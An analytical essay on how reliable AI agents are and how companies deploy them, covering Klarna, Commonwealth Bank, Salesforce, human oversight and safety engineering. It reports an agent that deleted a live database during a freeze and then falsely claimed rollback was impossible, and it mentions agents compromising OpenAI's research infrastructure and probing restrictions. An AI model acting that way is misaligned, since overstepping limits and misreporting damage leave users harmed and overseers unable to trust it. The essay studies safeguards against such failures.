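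Anthropic has released figures on how much work its researchers entrust to Claude. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A rise this fast is hard to explain if agents had made no progress on messy work. But the figures don't include a success rate that Naam could compare with OpenAI's 46%, and METR's outside assessment of the company doesn't make up for this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

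### The work between tasks

Narayanan argues that even if agents reached 99% on every task OpenAI's researchers delegate, they still would not automate research. In a comment on Anthropic's chart, he distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, and automating tasks from automating the whole process that connects them. He expects that AI can take on anything people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to write down. In the billing example, an agent might fix every bug it receives, but someone has to realise that customers are confused because the prices are badly explained, which no bug fix will solve.

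He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet by his account they ship new versions only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He has also studied agents doing open-ended research and found that they lacked creativity and judgement, but his argument does not depend on these weaknesses because developers may soon overcome them.

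The argument is weakest where AI can also be given the work that connects tasks. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair, then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. A year or two earlier, an engineer would probably have split that job into several requests and done the connecting work. Interviewees at OpenAI said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. As of August, though, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

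## What happened when companies put AI agents to work?

Whether a company gains by giving a task to an agent depends on how often the agent succeeds, what it costs to check the work, and how much harm a missed mistake does. Suppose a person does a task for $100. An agent attempts the same task for $5, somebody spends $20 worth of time checking the result, and a person redoes each failed task for $100. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost of delegating is

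5 + 20 + 100 × (1 − p)

This is less than $100 whenever p is above 25%, so an agent that fails most of the time can still save money. If a check costs $90 because the reviewer has to repeat most of the work, delegation saves money only when p is above 95%.

Mistakes that get past the check also raise the requirement. Suppose a check costs $20 again, but one failure in ten escapes and costs the company $10,000. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $10,000, or $1,090, and the agent has to succeed about 93% of the time. Without any checking, the answer depends entirely on the harm:

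| Checking | Cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20, finds every failure | $100 | 25% |
| $90, finds every failure | $100 | 95% |
| $20, misses one failure in ten | $100 if found, $10,000 if missed | 93% |
| None | $10,000 | 99% |
| None | $100 | 5% |

Cheaper AI would barely lower the 93% success rate the agent needs. A free agent would still need to succeed 92.7% of the time, whereas halving the share of failures that escape would lower the requirement to about 87%. The example also assumes that people never fail. If a person makes a $10,000 mistake in one task out of fifty, human work costs $300 a task with mistakes included, and the agent needs to succeed only about 78% of the time.

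OpenAI's agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, would easily meet a 25% requirement but fall far short of a 93% one. Coding often resembles the first row of the table because tests make the work easy to check. Customer service seems to resemble the last row, since a customer who gets a useless answer can usually ask for a person. But the customer is then doing the checking, and the company's accounts don't show the cost until annoyed customers leave.

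### Klarna's assistant and the return of human staff

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's first figures that February. The assistant handled two thirds of service chats and did the work of 700 full-time human agents, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to the year's profit. Conversations averaged two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which Klarna presented as a sign of fewer errors. Repeat inquiries measure errors only indirectly, because a customer who gets a wrong answer and gives up doesn't make one.

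In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cutting costs and that the result was "lower quality", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg story. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna's change was smaller than it sounded. The company began with two new human agents who logged in from home, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". He hoped that such recruits would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna still hired through outsourcing companies. The AI assistant kept its share of the work. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that headlines about a retreat were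 wrong and that the use of AI was accelerating.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and said the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Klarna had also lost experienced staff who knew how to answer them. The company maintained that satisfaction had not dropped, and later said that customers rated the assistant on a par with human agents. Leggett and Klarna could both be right, because if the assistant keeps the simple questions and passes on the rest, its ratings come from easier conversations than the human agents' ratings do.

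The most useful figure for judging progress is the share of chats the assistant handles. It was two thirds in February 2024, and Klarna reported the same share in May 2025. Between those dates, the assistant became able to tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service. The slow claim would predict a flat share despite such improvements, but this is weak evidence for it because the share also depends on which questions customers ask and how easily Klarna lets them reach a person.

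The savings are harder to judge. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million. Yet customer service and operations cost $50 million in that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna's active users grew by 32% over that year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Growth in demand can therefore explain the higher total even if the assistant worked well. Leggett also pointed out that the heaviest cost-cutting came while Klarna was preparing for its September 2025 stock-market listing, which gave the company a reason to advertise its savings.

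By 2026 Klarna had settled on using its assistant for easy questions and making human help what Siemiatkowski calls a "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show that revenue rose 27% in a year, while operating expenses, excluding direct transaction costs, rose 16%. The company credits both AI and general cost discipline, so these totals cannot show how much the service assistant contributed.

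Siemiatkowski now expects Klarna's workforce to shrink more slowly than he did in 2025. In May of that year, he expected it to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year, perhaps faster as the technology improved. In February 2026, Fortune reported that he expected it to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year (Fortune, 2026). If Klarna replaced nobody, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in two years, so a four-year decline implies that it will replace about half of those who leave.

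Klarna is also cautious with agents that act for customers. Siemiatkowski had hoped to release the first version of a digital financial assistant in 2025 and eventually have it negotiate interest rates and insurance premiums. On 17 November 2026, the company opened an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users* (2026). A wrong booking does more harm than a vague chat answer, so such an assistant needs a higher success rate before a company can safely offer it to everyone.

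### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this. According to its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

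In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said managers had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months. The 45 people could stay, move to another job at the bank or take the redundancy payment.

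What demonstrably failed was a forecast of demand, though news stories often cite this as a case of AI failing to replace people. If calls rise from 100,000 to 120,000 a month and a bot handles a tenth of them perfectly, staff still have 108,000 to answer, more than before the bot arrived. The bot may also have answered badly, leading people to ring back, but neither side's account includes an error rate. Labour relations decided the outcome, since a bank without a union and a tribunal to face might have gone ahead with the job cuts and coped with longer queues. The jobs made up less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre positions.

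The bank has since expanded its use of AI in customer service. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a new platform that handles more than two million conversations a month. A central agent works out what the customer wants and routes the conversation accordingly. A chatbot answers simple questions, looking up current public information when needed. Regulated matters, such as fraud disputes, follow a fixed sequence of steps. If a customer's words suggest distress or vulnerability, a human specialist takes over and receives an AI-written summary of the conversation.

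Commonwealth Bank said that 84.6% of its self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel. In August its chief executive, Matt Comyn, gave a figure of 86% at the bank's *Full Year Results Briefing* (2026). These figures are high for a service on this scale and are good evidence that a bank can leave a large amount of routine work to an automated system. They don't cover the roughly 50,000 phone calls the bank takes each day, which could be more than half of the platform's conversations. The bank may also be counting some conversations as resolved when the customer gave up.

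The bank plans to extend the platform beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. It has also begun a first controlled trial of agents working on the whole business loan process. Comyn expected the gross benefits of AI to exceed the bank's investment in the next financial year, which suggests they had not yet done so.

Job cuts at the bank have continued, mostly in technology. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts for the year by September, while the bank said that over 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles. The bank gave changing technology as one of several reasons. The union, which was negotiating a pay deal at the time, had earlier accused the bank of readvertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied.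 These numbers don't show how much work AI has taken over, for the same reason that the 45 restored jobs don't show how badly the voice bot worked.

### Salesforce and L'Oréal

Salesforce, an American business-software company, uses AI agents and sells them as Agentforce. In late summer 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce later said it had moved hundreds of those people to other departments. Benioff's figure also promoted a product the company sells, so it needs more evidence than his statement in an interview.

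That December, the technology news site The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were relying more on fixed rules. One executive said that models began to leave out instructions when given more than about eight. Vivint, a home-security company, had told its Agentforce agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but sometimes it didn't. Vivint and Salesforce solved this with an ordinary program that sends the survey every time.

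This is the clearest well-known example of unreliability as the Princeton metrics define it. The agent could send a survey and usually did, but not consistently. The remedy was simple because the step required no judgement. It would not help with a step such as deciding whether an angry customer deserves a refund, because nobody can write the rule for that in advance.

Salesforce kept selling Agentforce and reported annual recurring revenue from it of about $800 million at the end of January 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. This shows that companies were willing to buy agents, but a customer may pay for an agent long before trusting it with much work.

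L'Oréal, the French cosmetics company, uses AI mainly to help its human advisers. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a request. Handling a case now takes 64% less time. Shoppers at two of its brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can also use an AI service directly to track orders and get answers.

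Mistakes are easy to notice when a person is in charge of each case. An adviser can see at once that a discount code is for the wrong amount, so the agent needs only modest reliability to be worth using. Some of the time saved may have little to do with language models, since replacing 15 screens with one well-designed form would also have saved a lot.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

The best-known statistic about corporate AI, that 95% of pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. The report found that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. It counted a custom-built tool as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or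 profit.

Critics objected to the report's small sample, the short period over which the researchers looked for returns, and how they calculated the 95% failure rate. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated custom tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had a successful tool in use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes those that never ran one. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations having deployed them. The report recommends agents that learn and remember, and Project NANDA, which produced it, also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

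Even if the 95% figure were accurate, it would not measure unreliability. The report attributes the failures mainly to tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into the way people worked. A tool that never makes a mistake can still fail if using it takes longer than doing the job by hand.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks, and only the last is directly about reliability. The forecast still has a year to run, so it can't yet count as evidence. Whether it proves right will also depend on what counts as an agent project, since Gartner complained that many suppliers were selling ordinary chatbots and automation as "agents". In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day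 work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. Companies can easily cancel many projects and still adopt a tool quickly when it is cheap to try.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, compared with 39% in its 2025 survey. This is better evidence for the slow-diffusion view than the MIT figure. The models improved greatly between the two surveys, so if their abilities had been the only obstacle, more companies should have noticed a benefit. But the benefits may have grown among the 37%, and companies that pass their savings on to customers would see no increase in profit. The survey also doesn't distinguish between AI errors and slow reorganisation as causes of the limited effect on profit.

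About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. The overall figure is a poor measure of agent use because it includes owners who ask a chatbot to improve an advertisement, and it gives a small bakery the same weight as a large bank.

Revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, well above what superforecasters had expected for the end of the year. Coding agents account for some of the fastest growth. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that annualised revenue from its coding agent, Claude Code, had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion.

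Customers who pay for each use can stop at any time, so growth on this scale is hard to explain unless the tools are useful. But it doesn't show that they are dependable without supervision. The break-even calculation shows that a company can profit from an agent that fails most of the time if failures are easy to spot. Revenue can therefore rise quickly while the share of companies reporting an effect on profit does not, especially if much of the spending comes from software teams that can check code easily.

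### How much can a reversal show?

Companies announce successes to impress investors or sell products, and journalists like stories about overconfident executives who have to back down. Spectacular failures, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database, become famous, but a company that abandons a disappointing chatbot has no reason to tell anyone. Collecting more anecdotes doesn't correct this bias, because they still leave out the unpublicized failures and the tools that work without incident.

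In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, just under a third of US and Canadian hiring managers who had eliminated a role mainly because of AI said they had later hired someone for the same or a similar one, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). The most common reasons were that AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, and that the business still needed people who could manage relationships and knew how the organisation worked.

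The need for more oversight than expected is direct evidence of a reliability problem and is more informative than general regret about layoffs. The one-in-three figure is harder to interpret, because a manager who cut ten jobs and refilled one would count as having rehired, and companies also refill jobs they cut for reasons unrelated to AI. More than two thirds of the managers had not rehired, though some may do so later. Robert Half earns money when companies hire people, which is a reason to look for independent figures.

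Reversals are even harder to interpret because they come long after the systems were deployed. About fifteen months passed between the launch of Klarna's assistant and Siemiatkowski's admission that quality had suffered. METR's time horizon was doubling roughly every four months during that period, so the best models' horizons grew more than tenfold. Klarna improved its assistant in that time, but complaints that build up over a year are partly about versions that no longer exist. When a company tells a journalist that it has rehired staff, its evidence is usually about models at least a year old.

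Successes have a similar weakness as evidence. A bank's system may resolve 86% of conversations because the bank spent two years fitting it to its customers' questions, so that rate is a poor guide to how the same model would do at an insurance company next month. Customers may also ask harder questions as they get used to asking AI for more.

The reversals are mainly evidence about managers' judgement. Klarna stopped hiring and Commonwealth Bank announced redundancies before either knew how much work would be left for people, and both had to change course within about a year. On the slow-diffusion view, such misjudgements help slow adoption, because a company that has had to apologise to its staff will probably run a longer trial before cutting jobs again. The reversals do not limit how quickly the agents improve, and both companies were using AI more widely in 2026 than when they changed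 course.

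## Is reliability a property of the model or of the system around it?

Once an ordinary program handled Vivint's satisfaction surveys, every customer got one, even though the language model was no more consistent than before. Vivint's service is a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, procedures, safeguards and institutions that operate it. If such systems can be dependable even when the model is not, companies may not need several more nines of model reliability before they let agents work unsupervised. The two sides disagree about how long it takes to build those systems.

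### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could fail. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out when such a machine could still be trusted. The simplest method is to run three copies of a machine and let a further component report the majority result. That component can fail too. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the vote counter fails with probability ε, and all the failures are independent, the result is wrong with probability

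ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time. Voting cuts the error rate to 3.7% if the vote counter fails 1% of the time, but raises it to 12.2% if the counter fails 10% of the time. If the vote counters fail at least one time in six, repeated rounds of voting eventually make the output no better than a coin toss, however accurate the original copies were.

Von Neumann's more powerful scheme carried every signal on a large bundle of wires instead of a single wire. He imagined a computer with 2,500 tubes, each failing once in 200 operations, that had to run for eight hours between errors. Every signal would need about 14,000 wires, which was impractical in 1952. But a quarter more wires would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Once components are good enough (in this scheme, wrong less than about 1% of the time), engineers can get almost any reliability they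 want by adding more.

Von Neumann's proof assumes that components fail independently, which he called unrealistic. He warned that a badly wired machine could store its errors and keep repeating them. Copies of one AI model have a similar weakness because they often make the same errors. The scheme also can't correct a faulty design, because all 14,000 wires would carry the result of the wrong computation.

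### Does redundancy help or add risk?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful about backup components. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that two features make some systems prone to disaster. The first is complexity, which means that parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly affects others and leaves little time to step in. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that a "normal accident" happens when everyone tries hard to be safe, but several failures combine unexpectedly and spread. "Normal" here means inevitable, not frequent. Perrow doesn't count Chernobyl and Fukushima as normal accidents because he blames them on bad management.

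On this view, a safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted.

Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few disasters, reached the opposite conclusion. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed flight operations on US aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Almost everyone involved in a landing talks and listens on several channels at once, so that somebody will notice if anything is out of place. Many officers can do one another's jobs. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must halt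 flights on seeing a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both theories in its title confuse reliability with safety. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, the movement produced a brief signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. Every part had met its specification, so a backup copy of the software would have made the same mistake. A system can also be safe without being reliable, as with a chemical plant that never runs.

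This distinction settles much of the dispute. Redundancy protects against random failures of single parts in loosely coupled systems, a category in which Leveson and colleagues place aircraft carriers. It does little against design errors in complex, tightly coupled systems, which were Perrow's concern. Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. Leveson told the engineering magazine Control that industry should treat safety as a control problem rather than a failure problem, with designers identifying dangerous states and building in constraints that keep the system out of them.

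The carriers are also a doubtful model for other organisations. A sailor may only stop a landing, and stopping one is nearly always safe at sea, whereas a pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into another plane's path. The researchers chose organisations with good records and then described their habits, so their work can't show that the habits caused the records. But according to Dulac and colleagues, carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

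Using people as redundant safeguards can cause a further problem, which matters for anyone who plans to have several employees check an AI's work. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might not make nuclear plants more secure if one fault can defeat all the guards at once, if each guard leaves the work to the others, or if managers take more risks because they feel protected. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of these three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these problems show only that planners should think carefully about how many guards to use, and that extra guards may still bring a substantial benefit.

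Simple arithmetic supports both of them. If one reviewer catches 80% of an agent's mistakes, two equally careful reviewers working independently miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only half, they miss 25%, more than the 20% one careful reviewer would miss.

### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, applies this kind of thinking to AI. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a malicious website. The email may look just like a legitimate reminder about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the website. To avoid ever helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of blocked websites are much better placed to stop the attack.

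The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and other failures. They still see some use in work on the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements that safety is or isn't a model property, because some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it.

With accidents, the agent often does have the relevant context, and somebody may even have told it exactly what not to touch. The harm from a mistake still depends on what the agent can reach. If it deletes the wrong folder on an isolated test machine, somebody resets the machine, but the same command on a company's only copy of its records could ruin the company. This is why traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular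 weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with work on frontier models, which usually examines a model's behaviour apart from any specific application.

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists several established controls that companies can put around an agent. Sandboxing confines the agent to an isolated environment, and least-privilege access gives it only the permissions its task needs. Companies can also monitor for unusual behaviour and keep logs to investigate later. Other common safeguards are staging (trying a change on a copy of the system first), rollback (restoring an earlier version) and escalation (passing a decision to a person).

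Layers of this kind multiply. If an agent attempts a damaging action with probability a, a block stops a share b of those attempts, and rollback undoes a share r of the damage that gets through, the chance of lasting harm is

a × (1 − b) × (1 − r)

If an agent attempts something damaging in one task out of 1,000, the system around it blocks 99% of those attempts, and rollback repairs 90% of the rest, then lasting harm occurs in one task out of a million. Making the model attempt damaging actions a tenth as often would also cut the harm tenfold. But this calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not, because the same password that lets an agent delete a database may also let it delete the backups.

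Safeguards also limit harm much better than they improve the work. Permissions can stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier a million euros, but they can't make it understand a badly written contract. In the Princeton group's terms, safeguards mainly improve safety, while consistency still depends largely on the model. A company can therefore make a mediocre agent safe to try long before the agent is good enough to replace an employee.

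### What went wrong at Replit

Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing it and documenting the test online. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent also had a written instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

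When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked" when some queries came back empty. The deletion is well documented, but the explanation deserves little weight, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes his later post that the rollback worked, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly covers database changes.

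The freeze failed because it didn't take away the agent's ability to change the database. It worked only as long as the model obeyed it, which is Leveson's point about constraints. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes, which Fortune and NDTV describe:

| Weakness | Replit's response |
|---|---|
| The agent could alter the live database during development | Automatic separation of development and live databases |
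| Changes could go straight to the live system | Work on staging environments |
| The freeze depended on the model's obedience | A planning-only mode for discussing work without risk to the code |
| The user believed the agent's false account of the backups | Better rollback, with one-click restoration |

None of these changes requires a better language model. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data, and Lemkin might not have written about it. The backups had already kept the loss from becoming permanent.

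The model still mattered. It ignored clear instructions and then gave false information about the damage, and a competent engineer with the same access would rarely do either. Separation also limits how much of the job the agent can do alone, because somebody eventually has to change the live database, and a person must then make the change or at least approve it.

### How well do people catch an AI's mistakes?

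A person's approval is usually the last safeguard, but Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls collaboration between people and agents on multi-step tasks "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". Older research on automation gives good reasons to worry about this collaboration.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while also catching any engine faults that an automatic system missed. The volunteers caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept switching between high and low. In a second experiment, volunteers with no other tasks caught nearly all of them. People can monitor a machine well, but they do it badly when they are busy and the machine behaves predictably.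 Developers who run several agents at once work in similar conditions.

People also tend to accept wrong advice from a machine, a habit known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced, who could usually read the scans correctly, were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

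Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the errors lowered the average score on them by more than 20 points.

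These experiments contain far more errors than a good agent would make, and none of them let people check an answer by running a test, as programmers can. It is unclear which way the higher error rate skews the results. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may trust the agent even more, so the experiments could understate how often they would miss one. Human reviewers are also inconsistent even when no AI is involved, as the maintainers in METR's study of software repairs were.

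A less vigilant reviewer doesn't necessarily cancel out the gains from a better agent. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, so that 2% of tasks end up wrong. A later agent gets only 0.1% wrong, but its bored reviewer catches just 30% of those mistakes, so that 0.07% of tasks end up wrong. The agent's error rate fell 100-fold and the system's fell about 29-fold, which is still a large gain. However, the reviewer now contributes very little, and a company that counts on that person to stop a rare catastrophe has a much weaker safeguard than its procedures suggest.

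Companies could help human reviewers stay alert by giving them fewer agents to watch, planting known mistakes in the work, or requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Requiring approval for everything is probably the worst choice, because people soon learn to click "yes" without checking.

### Can companies copy safeguards as quickly as software?

Aircraft carriers give the slow side a strong argument. Rochlin and colleagues attribute the carriers' performance as much to their "history and continuity of operation" as to their design. Leveson and colleagues note that carriers changed only slowly over almost 75 years, and that air traffic control stayed much the same for 30, which gave people time to learn how things go wrong. Companies that use AI may get a new model every few months. If dependable organisations need stable technology, rapid progress in AI could even delay their development.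 The Princeton University researchers advise retesting agents regularly, because a newer model is not always more reliable, and they want an aviation-style reporting system for AI failures.

Replit's response supports the view that the system around a model can be made reliable quickly. Masad wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that staff began rolling out separate databases over the weekend after the deletion. Replit could protect all its customers with one change to the platform, whereas a navy has to train every crew. AI agents can also do much of the engineering, such as writing permission rules, testing restorations from backup and simulating attacks.

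Replit's slowness to adopt the safeguard supports the other side. Lemkin recalled that the first rule his technical chief had taught him was never to touch the production database, and he was already following it in 2005. The safeguard was at least twenty years old and would have taken little effort to copy, but Replit made it automatic only after a public embarrassment. Even then, it didn't spread everywhere. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a coding agent at another company, PocketOS, had recently deleted an entire production database. A few accidents can't establish how common the weakness is, but they show that a safeguard's existence is poor evidence that companies use it.

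Technical safeguards should therefore spread much faster than organisational ones. A sandbox works much the same way at a bank and at a hospital. But a hospital needs local knowledge, and often new rules, to decide which prescriptions an agent may change, whom the agent should contact when unsure and who is liable for a mistake. This makes slow diffusion across the economy more likely, even if models improve quickly.

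An AI company doing its own research can avoid most of those delays. It can save copies of its work and repeat failed experiments. It doesn't need approval from patients or customers, or from regulators for much of the work. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company paused training for only two weeks. But OpenAI is one of the best-equipped companies in the world, and its safeguards had still failed to contain its own agents.

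Automated research could also become the kind of system Perrow warned about. Thousands of copies of one model may share a flaw, and if they help train the next model, they may pass the flaw on before anyone notices. An agent that looks for ways around a restriction also doesn't fail at random the way a vacuum tube does. As these agents become more capable, a block that once stopped 99% of damaging actions may stop far fewer, so a company can't assume that a safeguard that worked on last year's model will work on the next one.

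## What do expert systems, Watson Health and self-driving cars show?

Several times in the past, AI has impressed people in demonstrations long before it was dependable. In the 1970s, a medical program matched specialists in a blinded test but never entered routine use. A car steered itself across most of the United States in 1995, but the public couldn't hail a driverless car until 25 years later. These histories support predictions of slow diffusion only if the causes of those delays still apply to today's agents.

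### MYCIN: expert advice that nobody used

An expert system is a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. It contained about 450 rules and 1,000 facts. To decide which bacteria to treat, it searched for rules that could identify them, then checked whether those rules' conditions held. If it lacked a fact, it searched for other rules that could supply it or prompted the doctor to enter it. It gave each conclusion a number for the strength of the evidence.

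Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less senior people prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

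| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most experts approved | Cases in which a treatable infection was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the test is good evidence that it was as good as the specialists but not that it was better. The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four rated penicillin unacceptable without a second drug.

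The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patients and written the summaries. MYCIN's builders had planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran it, and they stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978, the year before the evaluation appeared. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, they explain that a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the same building. The machines that could run MYCIN were expensive, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost. Doctors would also have been legally responsible for following advice they might not understand. The builders said they had been "naive" to believe that a proven need and high performance would be enough.

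Most of these obstacles had little to do with how often MYCIN was right, but its limits outside the test were a problem of reliability. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually didn't recognise their own limits. If a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died first without treatment for the diarrhoea.

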